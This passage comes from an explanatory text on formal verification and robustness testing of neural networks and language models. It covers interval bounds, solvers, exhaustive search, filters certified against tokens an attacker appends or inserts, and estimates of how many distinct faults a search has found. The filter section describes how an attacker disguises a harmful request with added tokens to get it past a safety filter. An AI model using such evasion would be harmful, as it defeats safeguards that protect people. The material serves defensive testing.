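The calculation takes about as much work as a few runs of the model, even for a review with $10^{19}$ versions. However, the limits can be too pessimistic. Suppose a margin is 1, plus 0.5 for each of three words that the search swaps, minus 2 if it swaps all three. The lowest margin is then 0.5, so the classifier never fails. Interval bounds take the worst case of each effect separately, so they combine no gain from the swaps with the full penalty of 2. The result is −1, which can't prove that the classifier is safe. The ranges usually widen at every layer, so deep networks may need special training to keep them narrow.

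Exact solvers avoid this problem by keeping track of which combinations of neuron states are possible. In a common type of network, each neuron either outputs a positive number or is switched off. A mixed-integer solver represents this choice with a yes/no variable. A network with 70 neurons has about $10^{21}$ combinations, and the solver rules out large groups of them at a time. Van Dijk describes 2018 work in which networks with at most 70 hidden neurons were already hard to solve. A 2019 method with tighter limits handled image classifiers with over 100,000 neurons, but only for small changes to each image. Another approach combined a solver with local search on networks of more than 1,000 neurons, but it took too long on some of the larger ones.

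In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) divide the area around an image into small steps and search it exhaustively, one network layer at a time. They applied the method to classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. If an image within the chosen area changes the label, the method is guaranteed to find it, provided that the steps are small enough that no label change is missed between them. Text doesn't need this condition because there are no inputs between a word and its replacement. The guarantee covers one image and one set of permitted changes, so the tester has to repeat the whole search for every other image.

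A safety filter can also come with a guarantee. Suppose a filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. The developer can run the filter on the full text and on 20 shortened versions, which leave out the last token, the last two tokens and so on. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so the filter is certain to flag it.

If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows quickly. For a 100-token text with up to three inserted tokens, the developer must check 166,751 versions. More checks also cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless texts and its errors are independent, running 21 checks would block 19 per cent of harmless messages. The guarantee also doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise in its original form, or one that the attacker rewords.

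Some models are safe by design against a limited kind of change, like the malware detectors without negative weights in Verwer and colleagues' competition. A chatbot that accepts any text has too many possible inputs to check, and a solver needs an exact formula for failure, which doesn't exist for harmful answers. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model's verdict could serve as the definition. A proof would then have to cover both models, and it would show only that the second model never labels an answer harmful.

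### One fault or many?

A search that finds hundreds of failure inputs may have found the same fault hundreds of times. Nearly every time GPT-5.4 reached the length limit in Eshra and colleagues' test, its hidden reasoning had used up all the permitted tokens and the service returned no visible answer. These failures may well have had a common cause, even though the prompts differed. García-Carrasco and colleagues similarly traced many of GPT-2's acronym errors largely to one component of the network.

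A tester can estimate how much variety remains to be found by sorting the failures by type and counting the types that have appeared only once. Suppose 50 independent runs each find a failure, and 46 of the failures are German answers to English questions, while the other four are each of a different type. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is then roughly 4 in 50, or 8 per cent (the Good–Turing estimate).

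The estimate applies only to failures that the same search can find. A search that always adds tokens after the question might keep finding inputs that make the model answer in German, while one that adds them before the question finds a different failure. The tester should change the neighbourhood, the starting inputs and the loss between groups of runs, not just the random seed.

Fixing a fault and searching again is a more direct test of whether the failures share a cause. Eshra and colleagues suggest using the prompts they found as extra training data, then re-estimating the same probability. The second estimate should use new prompts, because the model may have learned to handle only those in the training data. If the same type of failure occurs about as often in the new runs as before, the fault is still there.
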